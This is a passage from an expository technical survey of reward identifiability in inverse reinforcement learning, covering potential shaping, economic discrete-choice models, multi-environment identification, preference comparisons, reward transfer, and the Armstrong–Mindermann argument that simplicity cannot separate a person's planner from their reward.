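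With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 unknown numbers. The four probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives three independent numbers per state, or 300 in all. That leaves 100 free numbers, one value of v for each state. The rewards that fit a perfect agent's behaviour would instead form a set with all 400 dimensions. Any two rewards that fit the noisy agent differ by w(s) − γE[w(s′)], where w is the difference between their value functions. This expression is potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states.

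Setting v to zero everywhere gives one of the compatible rewards, λ log π(a|s), which is another vacuous reward for behaving as observed. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly make a similar choice, which amounts to assuming that the agent ignores the future.

In the two-state environment from the last section, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the agent earns 1 for moving to state 2 or staying there, and 0 otherwise. Both states offer the same rewards and destinations, so they are equally valuable, and the agent chooses the action leading to state 2 about 73 per cent of the time. If w is 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2, the resulting reward is 0 for staying in state 1, −8 for moving to state 2, 2 for staying in state 2 and 10 for leaving it. The agent follows the same policy under this new reward.

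If we know that the reward depends only on the current state, one noisy agent may be enough to infer it. If the two states have rewards r1 and r2, the log odds of moving from state 1 to state 2 are 0.9(r2 − r1). The agent moves 71 per cent of the time if the rewards are (0, 1) and 86 per cent of the time if they are (0, 2), whereas a perfect agent would always move in both cases. Only a constant added to both rewards remains unknown.

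According to Cao and colleagues, this works in deterministic environments if and only if all the states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The states are not all linked if, for example, every step leads from a daytime state to a night-time one or back. The agent's choices would then not affect how much time it spends in daytime states, so its behaviour would not reveal a bonus for being in them.

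### Bus engines and anchored rewards

Economists had already studied this problem under the name "dynamic discrete choice". A classic example is John Rust's 1987 model of how Harold Zurcher decided when to replace bus engines. In such models the decision-maker chooses without error, but takes into account an extra, randomly varying payoff for each option that the researcher can't see. If these payoffs follow an extreme-value distribution, the choice probabilities have the same exponential form as above. Cao and colleagues note that Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar published a similar result in 2002, with a different source of randomness.

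The data leave one number free in each state, so economists often fix one reward per state, for instance by setting the reward for a reference action to zero. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) calls this an anchor. If we anchor the reward for staying at zero in both states of our example, the formula gives 10 for moving to state 2 and −10 for leaving it. The anchored reward is unique and fits the agent's behaviour perfectly, but it is the true reward only if staying actually has zero reward in both states.

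The anchor can matter a great deal to economists. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so patterns in past behaviour are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. To predict how investors would respond to a tax on trading, an economist needs to know what they want from trading, and a wrong anchor could make the prediction wrong.

### A second discount rate or a second environment

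The table compares the original reward from the example with the anchored reward and the reward that gives 10 for leaving state 2. The last three rows give the probability that an agent with each reward chooses the action aimed at state 2. In the last row, the agent's attempts to move fail half the time and leave it where it was, but it still gets the reward for the action.

| | Original | Anchored | Pays for leaving |
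|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying in state 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for moving to state 2 | 1 | 10 | −8 |
| Reward for staying in state 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Reward for moving to state 1 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Probability with γ = 0.9 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Probability with γ = 0.5 | 73% | 99% | 5% |
| Probability with γ = 0.9 and unreliable moves | 73% | 86% | 55% |

An agent with the third reward loses 8 by moving to state 2, but state 2 is worth 10 more to it than state 1. The log odds of moving are therefore −8 + 10γ. For the anchored reward they are 10 − 10γ, and for the original they are always 1. All three equal 1 when γ = 0.9 but differ at every other discount rate, so watching a second agent with the same reward and a different discount rate would distinguish the three rewards.

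In general, two rewards can fit both agents only if their difference takes the form of shaping in both environments:

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

for every state and action, where the tildes mark the second agent's discount rate, transition probabilities and shaping function. Constant functions w and w̃ always provide solutions. Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if every solution has at least one constant function. The two rewards can then differ only by a constant, which never affects behaviour. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 equations in 200 unknowns, so the condition holds if the actions have sufficiently varied effects.

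Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a way to calculate whether this condition holds. They put the coefficients of the equations into a matrix and showed that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank is one less than its number of columns. They tested this on a grid of 100 squares, where the rank must be 199, with two agents whose moves had different amounts of randomness. The condition held, and they recovered the reward up to a constant. They also recovered it when only the discount rate differed between the agents.

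A second discount rate helps only under the same condition that lets a single noisy agent reveal a state-only reward, so it would fail if day and night strictly alternated. Some ambiguity remains however many agents and environments we observe. If the weather changes independently of everything an agent does, a bonus for sunny days never affects its choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward if the state includes a variable of this kind.

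A reward that has not been identified may still predict the right policy in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward inferred from two environments is guaranteed to give the right policy in a third if and only if observing an expert in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. In a grid with wind, observing four agents under different wind patterns was enough to find the best policy for a new pattern, although it did not identify the reward. In a model of a company's investment decisions, the reward was not identified because the matrix had a rank of 552 and identification required 799. Rolland and colleagues could recover the reward exactly when they assumed it was a weighted sum of three known quantities, including sales and capital.

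A deadline can make the reward identifiable without a second agent. On its last step an agent has no future to consider, so its choices depend only on immediate rewards. With the reward for leaving, it would move from state 1 to state 2 on that step only 0.03 per cent of the time. Kuno Kim and colleagues used this idea in 2021 to work out which deterministic environments allow identification, and Cao and colleagues extended their result to environments with random transitions. The reward must stay the same over time, and the observer must know of any reward given at the end. In a deterministic environment, the reward can then be identified if the agent can remain in its starting state and can reach every other state with at least one step to spare. Identification again fails in an environment that strictly alternates between day and night, because the starting state and the time determine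 whether it is day.

### Choosing the environments

If the experimenter can design the environments, they can learn how much even a perfect agent values different things. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent might value only x, or it might also place a smaller value on a square y along the way. The experimenter can distinguish these explanations by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, the experimenter learns something about their relative values.

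Amin and Singh distinguish between ambiguity that more experiments can remove and ambiguity that comes only from how we write the reward, such as its scale or an added constant.

They then show how quickly an experimenter with complete control over the environment could remove the rest. First, she groups the states into pairs and lets the agent stay in its state or switch to the other. Its choices show which state in each pair it prefers. With 100 states, seven rounds are enough to find the best state, and seven more to find the worst. In every other state, she then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that sends the agent permanently to the best or the worst state, like the lotteries between holidays described earlier. She adjusts the odds in all the states at once, so each round halves the uncertainty about every reward. Seven more rounds bring the error below 0.01 on a scale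 from 0 to 1, for a total of about 21 environments.

Amin and Singh consider this much control unrealistic, so they also studied an experimenter who can only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With every single-maze method they tried, the largest error in the inferred rewards was at least 5. They propose instead to keep choosing the maze that would, in the worst case, rule out as many of the still-compatible rewards as possible. They prove that this needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

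Varied tasks are still needed when the agent cooperates. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) discusses a proposal in which a human helps a machine learn the reward while they act together, and notes that the ambiguity remains if they share only one task.

### Comparing stretches of behaviour

Researchers can show someone two stretches of behaviour and ask which is better, instead of watching an agent act. In a common model, the person chooses each stretch with probability proportional to e^(βG), where G is the stretch's total discounted reward and β is the inverse of the temperature. Skalse and colleagues worked out what unlimited data of this kind would determine about the reward.

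If the stretches can be fragments of any length, the answers determine the exact reward for every step that can occur. The proof uses a comparison between a single step and an empty fragment, whose total reward is zero. If β = 1 and the person prefers the step 73 per cent of the time, its reward is 1. The answers are less informative if the person compares only whole trajectories, which begin in a permitted starting state and never end. Shaping changes each trajectory's total by an amount that depends only on the starting state, so it doesn't affect the answers if the potential is the same in all starting states.

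A person who never makes mistakes can reveal less. If the agent gets a positive reward on its first step and nothing afterwards, this person always prefers the first step to an empty fragment, whether the reward is 1 or 1,000. In other environments, comparisons between longer fragments can determine the ratios between rewards. For example, if one action earns 1 and another earns 1 + γ, taking the first twice is as good as taking the second once, and changing the ratio would break the tie.

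| Data | What remains unknown about steps that can occur |
|---|---|
| Policy of a noisy agent | Potential shaping, and how rewards vary between outcomes of an action with the same average |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in all starting states |
| Error-free choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | The same shaping, and the scale of the reward |
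| Error-free ranking of whole trajectories | At least the same shaping and the scale |
| Error-free ranking of fragments | The scale, and in some environments everything except the order and sign of rewards for single steps |

The advantage of noisy answers depends on the kind of noise. If a person picked the worse option 10 per cent of the time however much worse it was, an observer could learn only the order of the options from the frequencies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that many kinds of noise lack this advantage, and that real data sets are finite. Large differences would also be hard to measure in practice, because the person would almost never choose the worse option.

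### Using an inferred reward in a new environment

Skalse and colleagues show that a reward that fits perfectly in one environment can be useless in another when rewards depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. A noisy agent's policy, like a perfect agent's, determines at most the average reward for each action. So if an action has two equally likely outcomes, each with a true reward of 5, rewards of −520 and 530 fit equally well. In an environment where the first outcome has probability 0.6, these rewards average −100, while the true average is still 5.

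We could have produced any other number in place of −100. The two rewards have to satisfy two linear equations, one for the average in the old environment and one for the new. Two different lists of probabilities are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution. The inferred reward is therefore arbitrary for every state and action whose transition probabilities change, however small the change. This result holds for any data that depend on the reward only through the values of actions.

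This kind of ambiguity disappears if the reward can't depend on the next state, because each action in a given state then has only one reward. Potential shaping remains, which is why the rewards in the earlier table disagree about the new environments. The results on identification from two environments also assume that the reward doesn't depend on the next state. If it does, the average reward for an action may change with the transition probabilities, and the two agents may not share a single function f(s, a).

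Even with this assumption, meeting the condition for identification doesn't guarantee good predictions from finite data. In the two-state example, the condition holds if moves are perfectly reliable in one environment and fail 1 per cent of the time in the other. But in the second environment, an agent with the original reward would choose the action aimed at state 2 73.1 per cent of the time, and an agent with the reward for leaving would choose it 72.9 per cent of the time. An observer would need about a quarter of a million choices to detect this difference with reasonable confidence.

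Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a more extreme example. An agent wants to be in one of two states, but in both observed environments its actions have almost no effect on where it goes. The exact opposite of its reward fits its behaviour nearly as well as the true reward does, but leads to poor results in a third environment where actions matter.

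Their solution is to measure how different the two environments are. The reward changes that an observer can't detect in a given environment form a subspace of all possible changes. The subspaces for two environments always share the constant changes, and θ is the smallest angle between them once we set these aside. A small θ means that some other change is almost undetectable in both environments. If both agents come within ε of optimal performance under the inferred reward, then in any environment with the same states and actions, a policy trained on that reward falls short by at most

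ε / (c · sin²(θ/2))

where c depends on the problem. The theorem assumes that the agents share a reward, that they choose with an entropy bonus or something similar, and that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency. A companion result guarantees that a reward inferred from a single agent works approximately in environments sufficiently similar to the agent's own.

These guarantees are very weak in practice. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger than the temperature, two of the factors in 1/c alone can multiply to about 8 × 10¹⁵. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that this is a worst case. In their simulations of agents on a windy grid, the inferred rewards transferred better when stronger winds made the two environments more different, as expected from the theorem.

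*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) improves the estimates, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It proves that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories, even if the agent doesn't visit every state. This error includes only differences in weights that affect behaviour in the observed environment, so more trajectories won't remove the ambiguity from shaping.

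Hao and colleagues study transfer from one environment to another with different transition probabilities, a different discount rate or a different temperature. Estimating the reward first and then planning with it carries errors in the estimate directly into the plan. They show that solving both problems together removes the largest part of this effect. Their method needs data that cover the relevant situations in both environments. It also needs an anchor, which lets it work with a single observed environment, but better estimation won't correct a wrong anchor.

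*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) also studies how to choose environments, but for noisy agents. Its algorithm first cycles through all the available environments to estimate the reward roughly, then repeatedly picks the one that should reveal most about what is still uncertain. After the first phase, the worst loss across the available environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are. In a new environment, there may be additional loss that more data can't remove, because behaviour there may depend on aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

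In tests on 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase needed 20 trajectories to do as well as cycling through the mazes did with 100. This version often chose mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. The agent wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally rewarding.

Another of their experiments shows that a reward inferred from a single environment can transfer badly. They trained several methods on 100 trajectories and measured the worst loss across 1,000 new environments. With a varied set of training environments, the version that skipped the first phase had a loss of 0.13. A reward inferred from one environment had a loss of 0.24, worse than the 0.20 from copying the agent's policy. Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that they know the agent's temperature. If the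 assumed temperature is wrong, their guarantees include an extra error that grows with how far the agent falls short of optimal behaviour under the assumed model.

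## A person whose beliefs and rationality are also unknown

The agents in the last two sections knew how their environments worked, and the observer knew how they turned rewards into actions. With a person, we can rely on neither. Suppose that Maya takes an umbrella to work. She may think there is a 20 per cent chance of rain and find getting wet six times as bad as carrying the umbrella. Leaving it at home is then, on average, 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 times as bad as carrying it, so she should take it. But she may instead think there is a 60 per cent chance of rain and find getting wet only twice as bad as carrying the umbrella. Leaving it at home is then 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times as bad, so she should still take it.

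New evidence can separate these two explanations. Suppose Maya's barometer shows a reading that occurs three quarters as often before rain as before dry weather. By Bayes' rule, her odds of rain fall to three quarters of what they were. If she started with a belief of 20 per cent, it falls to about 16 per cent, the expected cost of leaving the umbrella falls to 0.95, and she leaves it. If she started with a belief of 60 per cent, it falls to about 53 per cent, the expected cost is 1.06, and she takes the umbrella.

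However, a slightly different dislike of getting wet would make the 60 per cent belief lead to the same choices as the 20 per cent belief, whatever the barometer showed. Suppose Maya considers getting wet k times as bad as carrying the umbrella. If it rains, leaving the umbrella is worse than taking it by k − 1. If it stays dry, taking it is worse by 1. Her choice therefore depends on her odds of rain multiplied by k − 1. In the first explanation, this product is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 before she checks the barometer. A belief of 60 per cent means odds of 1.5, which give the same product if k is about 1.83. Each barometer reading multiplies both products by the same number, so the two explanations lead to the same choice after any reading.

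Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar, in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, give the general form of this trade-off. A person gets a noisy measurement x of some quantity s, such as the length of a time interval, and chooses the estimate ŝ that minimises

∫ prior(s) · likelihood(x|s) · loss(s, ŝ) ds

The prior describes how common she thinks each value of s is, and the likelihood describes how probable she thinks the measurement x would be for each value. If we multiply the prior by φ₁(s), the likelihood by φ₂(s) and the loss by φ₃(s), and φ₁(s)φ₂(s)φ₃(s) is the same positive constant for every s, the integral is only multiplied by that constant, so the best estimate stays the same for every measurement. The methods for recovering a forecaster's loss avoided this ambiguity by assuming that her probabilities were accurate, or that she used her information well.

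### The complete class theorem

Nearly all sensible behaviour is optimal under some set of beliefs. The statistician Abraham Wald proved this in the 1940s in what is now called the complete class theorem. A decision rule specifies what to do after each possible observation, and its risk in a given state of the world is its average loss in that state. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it.

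The theorem applies to a decision-maker who can randomise between rules. If there are finitely many states, every admissible rule minimises the average risk under some prior over the states. If the set of achievable risks is also closed and bounded below, any rule that minimises the average risk under no prior is dominated by a rule that minimises it under some prior.

With two states, we can draw the proof of the first part on a graph. We plot each rule as a point (r₁, r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are its risks in the two states. Randomising between two rules gives the points on the line between them, so the achievable points form a convex region. An admissible point has no achievable point below it and to its left, so we can draw a straight line through it that separates the region from the points below and to the left. This line has the equation a·r₁ + b·r₂ = constant, where neither a nor b is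 negative. If we rescale a and b to sum to 1, they become probabilities, and the admissible rule minimises the average risk under those probabilities.

The theorem needs further conditions when there are infinitely many states, and some admissible rules are then only limits of rules that are optimal under a prior. One example is the sample average, used to estimate the centre of a bell curve when that centre could be anywhere on the number line.

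Suppose that Maya takes her umbrella whenever the barometer reading is more than 0.8 times as common before rain as before dry weather. If getting wet is k times as bad as carrying the umbrella, this rule is optimal for any k above 1, as long as her odds of rain before she reads the barometer are 1.25/(k − 1). For example, if k were 101, her initial estimate of the chance of rain would have to be about 1.2 per cent. But if getting wet were less bad than carrying the umbrella, no belief about the weather could justify taking it. We can therefore learn a little from her behaviour about how she weighs getting wet against carrying the umbrella, even if we know nothing about her beliefs.

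We can also turn rewards into beliefs entirely. Friston and Ao (2011) ask in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* whether explanations of adaptive behaviour need rewards at all. In their account, an agent acts to avoid surprising states, those that are improbable for its kind, such as being out of water for a fish. The surprise of a state s is −ln p(s). In a simple version of this translation, we take any reward R and make p(s) proportional to e^(R(s)). Average surprise then equals a constant minus average reward, so minimising average surprise maximises average reward. A Maya who wants to be dry would do the same things as a Maya who expects to be dry and acts to make this come true.

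### Switching between equivalent priors and costs

Someone might also behave optimally without having separate beliefs and costs. *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers* (Sohn and Jazayeri, 2021) contrasts two views of how people decide under uncertainty. In Bayesian decision theory, people build and combine internal models of what they have sensed in the past and of the costs of different outcomes. On the other view, people improve their decisions by trial and error, without an explicit model of either. Both views can explain why someone performs well after practice.

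To test whether people learn by trial and error or use separate models of the prior and the cost, Sohn and Jazayeri looked for different pairs of priors and costs that require the same optimal behaviour. They call these pairs metamers, a word that normally refers to colours that look identical but contain different mixtures of wavelengths. They then switched people from one pair to its metamer and measured whether behaviour changed. A trial-and-error learner has no reason to change, because the old behaviour is still optimal. Someone with separate models has to revise both, and may behave differently until she has finished.

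In a made-up timing task, a person estimates intervals that last either 600 or 800 milliseconds. At first the two are equally common, but squared errors on long intervals count three times as much as those on short ones. After a switch, long intervals are three times as common as short ones, and errors on both count equally. If her senses give her no clue about a particular interval, her best estimate is 750 milliseconds both before and after the switch. If they do give her a clue, her best estimate is still the same before and after, because the clue multiplies the same products of probability and error weight.

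| What she has revised since the switch | Her best estimate (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Neither model | 750 |
| Only the costs | 700 |
| Only the prior | 780 |
| Both, but only halfway | 754 |
| Both completely | 750 |

Sohn and Jazayeri applied the method to two experiments that researchers had traditionally explained with Bayesian theory. One was an interval timing task, in which people judge how much time has passed. The other was a visuomotor rotation task, in which people steer a cursor that moves at an angle to their hand's movement and must learn to compensate. The results supported the Bayesian learning strategy for interval timing but not for visuomotor rotation.

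So for the rotation task, a prior and a cost that fit people's trained behaviour may be only a convenient description of it. But the negative result is weaker evidence than the positive one, because an experimenter could easily miss a small error. In the example, someone who revised both models at the same pace would be only 4 milliseconds off halfway through. The positive result makes it plausible that people keep track of the prior and the cost separately in a timing task, but an observer still has to work out which ones they have.

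### Estimating people's costs

Acerbi and colleagues list three ways to constrain the answer. Theory may limit the form of the likelihood, for example if we know what kind of noise affects the senses. Experimenters may assume that people adopt the loss function that the task's reward system imposes. They can also take more measurements, in separate experiments or under different conditions in the same one.

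An earlier study by two of the same researchers combined several of these approaches. Acerbi, Wolpert and Vijayakumar (2012), in *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing*, asked people to reproduce time intervals. They varied the distribution of the intervals, from uniform to highly skewed or double-peaked, and how errors affected the performance feedback.

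The choice of design can make a large difference. In their later paper, Acerbi and colleagues simulated a person reproducing intervals of 494 to 847 milliseconds, and tested how accurately four designs would recover her prior. Under the baseline design, the analysis did not reliably separate noise in her perception from noise in her movements. Its estimates of the two were negatively correlated and differed from the true values. The best design had a 79 per cent chance of recovering the prior more accurately than the other three, compared with 6 per cent for the baseline. In a second case, on speed perception, the recovered prior and noise were fairly robust.

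Recent estimates suggest that the usual assumptions about people's costs are wrong. In *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs*, Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2026) reanalysed various published experiments with a method that can infer several families of cost function from behaviour. Quadratic costs, the common assumption, did not best describe behaviour in any data set. The best-fitting costs were always asymmetric, and most included a cost for the effort of moving. In most tasks, people's priors matched the true distribution of stimuli well.

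Effort costs are easy to confuse with priors. Imagine that someone asked to move a cursor to a target at distance x always stops at about 0.8x. She may expect targets to be close to the starting point. If her prior is a bell curve centred there, with four times the variance of her perceptual noise, her best estimate of the distance is 0.8x. Or she may have no such expectation but find movement tiring. If the cost of effort is a quarter of the squared distance she moves, and the cost of missing is the squared error, 0.8x is again the best place to stop. We can tell the two explanations apart by blurring the target. If blurring makes the variance of her perceptual noise four times as large, she would stop at 0.5x if the prior were responsible, but still at 0.8x if the effort cost were. Niehues and colleagues found that data with several levels of perceptual uncertainty could distinguish priors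 from costs that include effort.

This works because the experimenter knows how the blur should affect a person who combines her beliefs and costs correctly. If she might also make mistakes in combining them, even a complete record of her behaviour can be interpreted in many more ways.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Economists often rule out such mistakes by assumption. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Gillingham and colleagues of Denmark's tax on new cars, long one of the highest in the world. The tax had varied too little to predict the effect of a large cut from past changes, so the researchers inferred what drivers wanted from the cars they owned and traded. They calculated that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would make most Danes better off, increase total tax revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Like other work of its kind,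 the study assumes that people choose rationally given their beliefs. If some buyers forget about fuel costs, their purchases could reflect different preferences from the ones inferred, and the estimated benefits could change.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without assuming anything about a person's rationality. They describe the person by a reward function R and a planner p, the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes her skill and all her biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π. To separate this problem from that of limited data, they assume that the observer already knows the environment and her whole policy, and so can predict everything she does.

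Every possible reward then belongs to some compatible pair. For any R, we can simply define a planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. Three pairs are especially easy to construct:

- The planner outputs π whatever the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
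- The planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

We can also negate both parts of any compatible pair of planner p and reward R. Let −p be the planner that gives each reward the policy p would give its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. For example, a perfect maximiser of R behaves the same way as a perfect minimiser of −R.

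These interpretations can call for very different kinds of help. Say Maya takes her umbrella on every rainy day except Mondays, when she is always in a hurry. Most of us would conclude that she wants to stay dry and forgets the umbrella on Mondays. The table shows what a helper should do under this interpretation and four others that fit her behaviour equally well.

| Planner | Reward | Help on a rainy Monday | Help on a rainy Tuesday |
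|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, except in a hurry | For staying dry | Hand her the umbrella | Leave her alone |
| Always takes the best action | For doing what she does | Leave her alone | Leave her alone |
| Always takes the worst action | For not doing what she does | Hand her the umbrella | Take it away |
| Reverse of the first planner | For getting wet | Leave her alone | Take it away |
| Ignores the reward | None | Nothing matters | Nothing matters |

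A cautious helper can't avoid the problem by looking for a policy that does fairly well under every reward. For any policy, the total reward under −R is minus the total under R. Let H and G be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could achieve under R, and V the total that the helper's policy achieves under R. The helper's shortfall from the best possible total is H − V if the true reward is R, and V − G if it is −R. These shortfalls add up to H − G, so at least one of them is half of H − G or more. If R is the reward with the widest gap between H and G, then H − G is the worst shortfall that any policy could have under any reward, and the helper's policy has at least half that shortfall under either R or −R. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on agents that receive a corrupted reward signal.

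Watching Maya in more environments doesn't help by itself, because the reversed pair makes the same predictions as the original in all of them. In this respect the problem is worse than the ambiguities that Armstrong and Mindermann cite from Amin and Singh, which are either harmless or disappear when the experimenter varies the environment enough.

### Why simplicity may not help

When many hypotheses fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a preference known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result concerns whether Occam's razor would favour the reasonable interpretation of a person's behaviour. They measure an object's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of it. Under a simplicity prior, a hypothesis's weight typically halves with each extra bit of complexity.

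We can produce the policy from any compatible pair by running its planner on its reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. We can also build each of the three pairs in the list from the policy with a few short instructions, so none of them can be much more complex than the policy. All three are therefore close to the minimum complexity of any compatible pair. Reversing a pair adds only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

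The paper gives a separate argument that the reasonable pair is more complex than these, based on evidence rather than proof. A reasonable pair has to specify which parts of someone's behaviour are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would need numbers for many such effects. The policy specifies what the person would pay, but not whether any part of the price is an error.

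People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study that found systematic differences between American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour. In another, by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. If the division into preferences and mistakes depends on who makes it, the division must contain information that isn't in the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and scientists have long looked for a simple procedure for making this division and haven't found one. They call this failure indicative, but not a proof.

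Suppose the policy takes a million bits to describe, the reward for copying it adds 100 bits, and marking Maya's mistakes adds 1,000. A simplicity prior would then favour the copying reward over the reasonable one by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰.

The argument depends on the programming language, which affects how long a program is. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair has the code "0" and every other pair has an extremely long code. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a few basic operations, such as reversing a pair or finding the action with the highest reward, to have short programs. This seems fair, since a language designed around the right answer would not help anyone who didn't already know that answer.

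It is less clear that the reasonable pair is more complex than the policy. The shortest way to describe Maya's behaviour may be to describe what she wants and how she thinks, and derive the behaviour from those. The shortest program for her policy would then already contain something like the reasonable pair. The three pairs in the list would be at most a few bits simpler, because each of them contains the policy. Whether this is true depends on how human brains work, and on whether the shortest program separates wants from thinking in the way people would endorse on reflection.

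If the objection is right, the reasonable pair is roughly tied with its rivals, and small differences in length matter. A simplicity prior makes a pair about 1,000 times as probable as one that is ten bits longer, even if both are close to the minimum. But we have no particular reason to expect that difference to favour the right pair over its reverse. A program that finds the highest number in a list is about as long as one that finds the lowest, and a program that scores staying dry as +1 is about as long as one that scores it as −1.

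This argument does not undermine Occam's razor everywhere, even though any theory has a reversed version that makes the same predictions. If physicists called electrons positive and protons negative, and changed the signs in their equations to match, their predictions would stay the same. They can treat the sign of a charge as a convention because they always use it together with the equations. The ambiguity is likewise harmless for predicting what Maya will do, but a helper keeps the reward and discards the planner, so the reward's sign determines whether the help does her good or harm.

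*Preferences as an instinctive stance* draws a similar distinction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended describing a system in terms of beliefs and desires when this helps us predict it, which he called taking the intentional stance. The essay describes a "preference stance" for working out people's preferences so that we can satisfy them. The best description for predicting people need not be the best one for satisfying their preferences.

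### Assumptions about when people err

People constantly judge what others want and what mistakes those people make, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation. These are called normative assumptions because they concern which behaviour counts as approximately rational and which rewards are likely.

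Even weak normative assumptions can exclude many interpretations. If we assume that Maya makes the right choice on most rainy days, we can exclude the rewards for getting wet and for doing the opposite of what she does. If we also assume that what she wants doesn't depend on the day of the week, we can exclude the reward for doing exactly what she does. Of the five interpretations in the table, this leaves the reasonable one and the empty reward, and we can exclude the empty reward by assuming that she wants something. But these assumptions would mislead us if Maya didn't need an umbrella on Mondays because she drove to work.

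The familiar Boltzmann-rational model is a much stronger assumption of this kind. It treats mistakes as random, whereas many human mistakes are systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes distort the inference. If Maya forgets her umbrella every Monday, an observer using this model will conclude that she doesn't want it on Mondays, and will become more confident every week.

Some researchers hope to explain such mistakes as a sensible use of limited mental resources. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) used people's choices to estimate the penalty for mental effort. A quadratic penalty fitted best, so each increase in the complexity of a person's policy adds a larger penalty than the last. With such a theory, we could predict which planners to expect. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is extremely difficult in practice. They also object that treating biases as optimal for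 our ancestors' environments assumes that people have roughly the same goals as evolution, which they do not.

Data from several settings become useful once we add an assumption that connects them. Suppose Maya plays a simple game for money and picks the more profitable option nine times out of ten. If she wants the money, her planner in the game is fairly rational. If she uses the same planner when she decides about umbrellas, we can infer what she wants from what she does. Either condition could fail, since she might not care about small sums, and she might think more carefully in a game than on her way out of the door. Skalse cites an experimental study in which Shah and colleagues (2019) learned the model of behaviour and the reward in two separate steps and concluded that this approach has significant practical challenges.

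Evidence from inside the brain could narrow the set further, because the planner and reward in the argument above only have to produce the right behaviour. If Maya's brain represented the prospect of getting wet, and a signal that normally accompanies bad outcomes then made her reach for the umbrella, it would be much harder to believe that she was trying to get wet and failing. Asking her what she wants could also help, but her answers are behaviour too, and the reversed planner fits them if we suppose that she systematically says the opposite of what she means. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's reports of their own values can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions. We would therefore still need to assume which signals or statements reveal what she wants, though this may be easier to defend than an assumption about all of her behaviour at once.

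### When the model of rationality is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers choose a model of how people turn rewards into behaviour and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Alessandro Abate argue that such a model will never be completely right, except possibly in very narrow domains, because a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. They therefore ask whether a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward.

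Some errors in an observer's model of a person are harmless. Suppose the observer wrongly assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, but the person's most frequent action in each state is in fact the best one. The model assigns the highest value to the most frequent action, so the inferred reward has the same best actions as the true reward. Optimizing the inferred reward in the same environment therefore produces the right policy, even if all its values are wrong.

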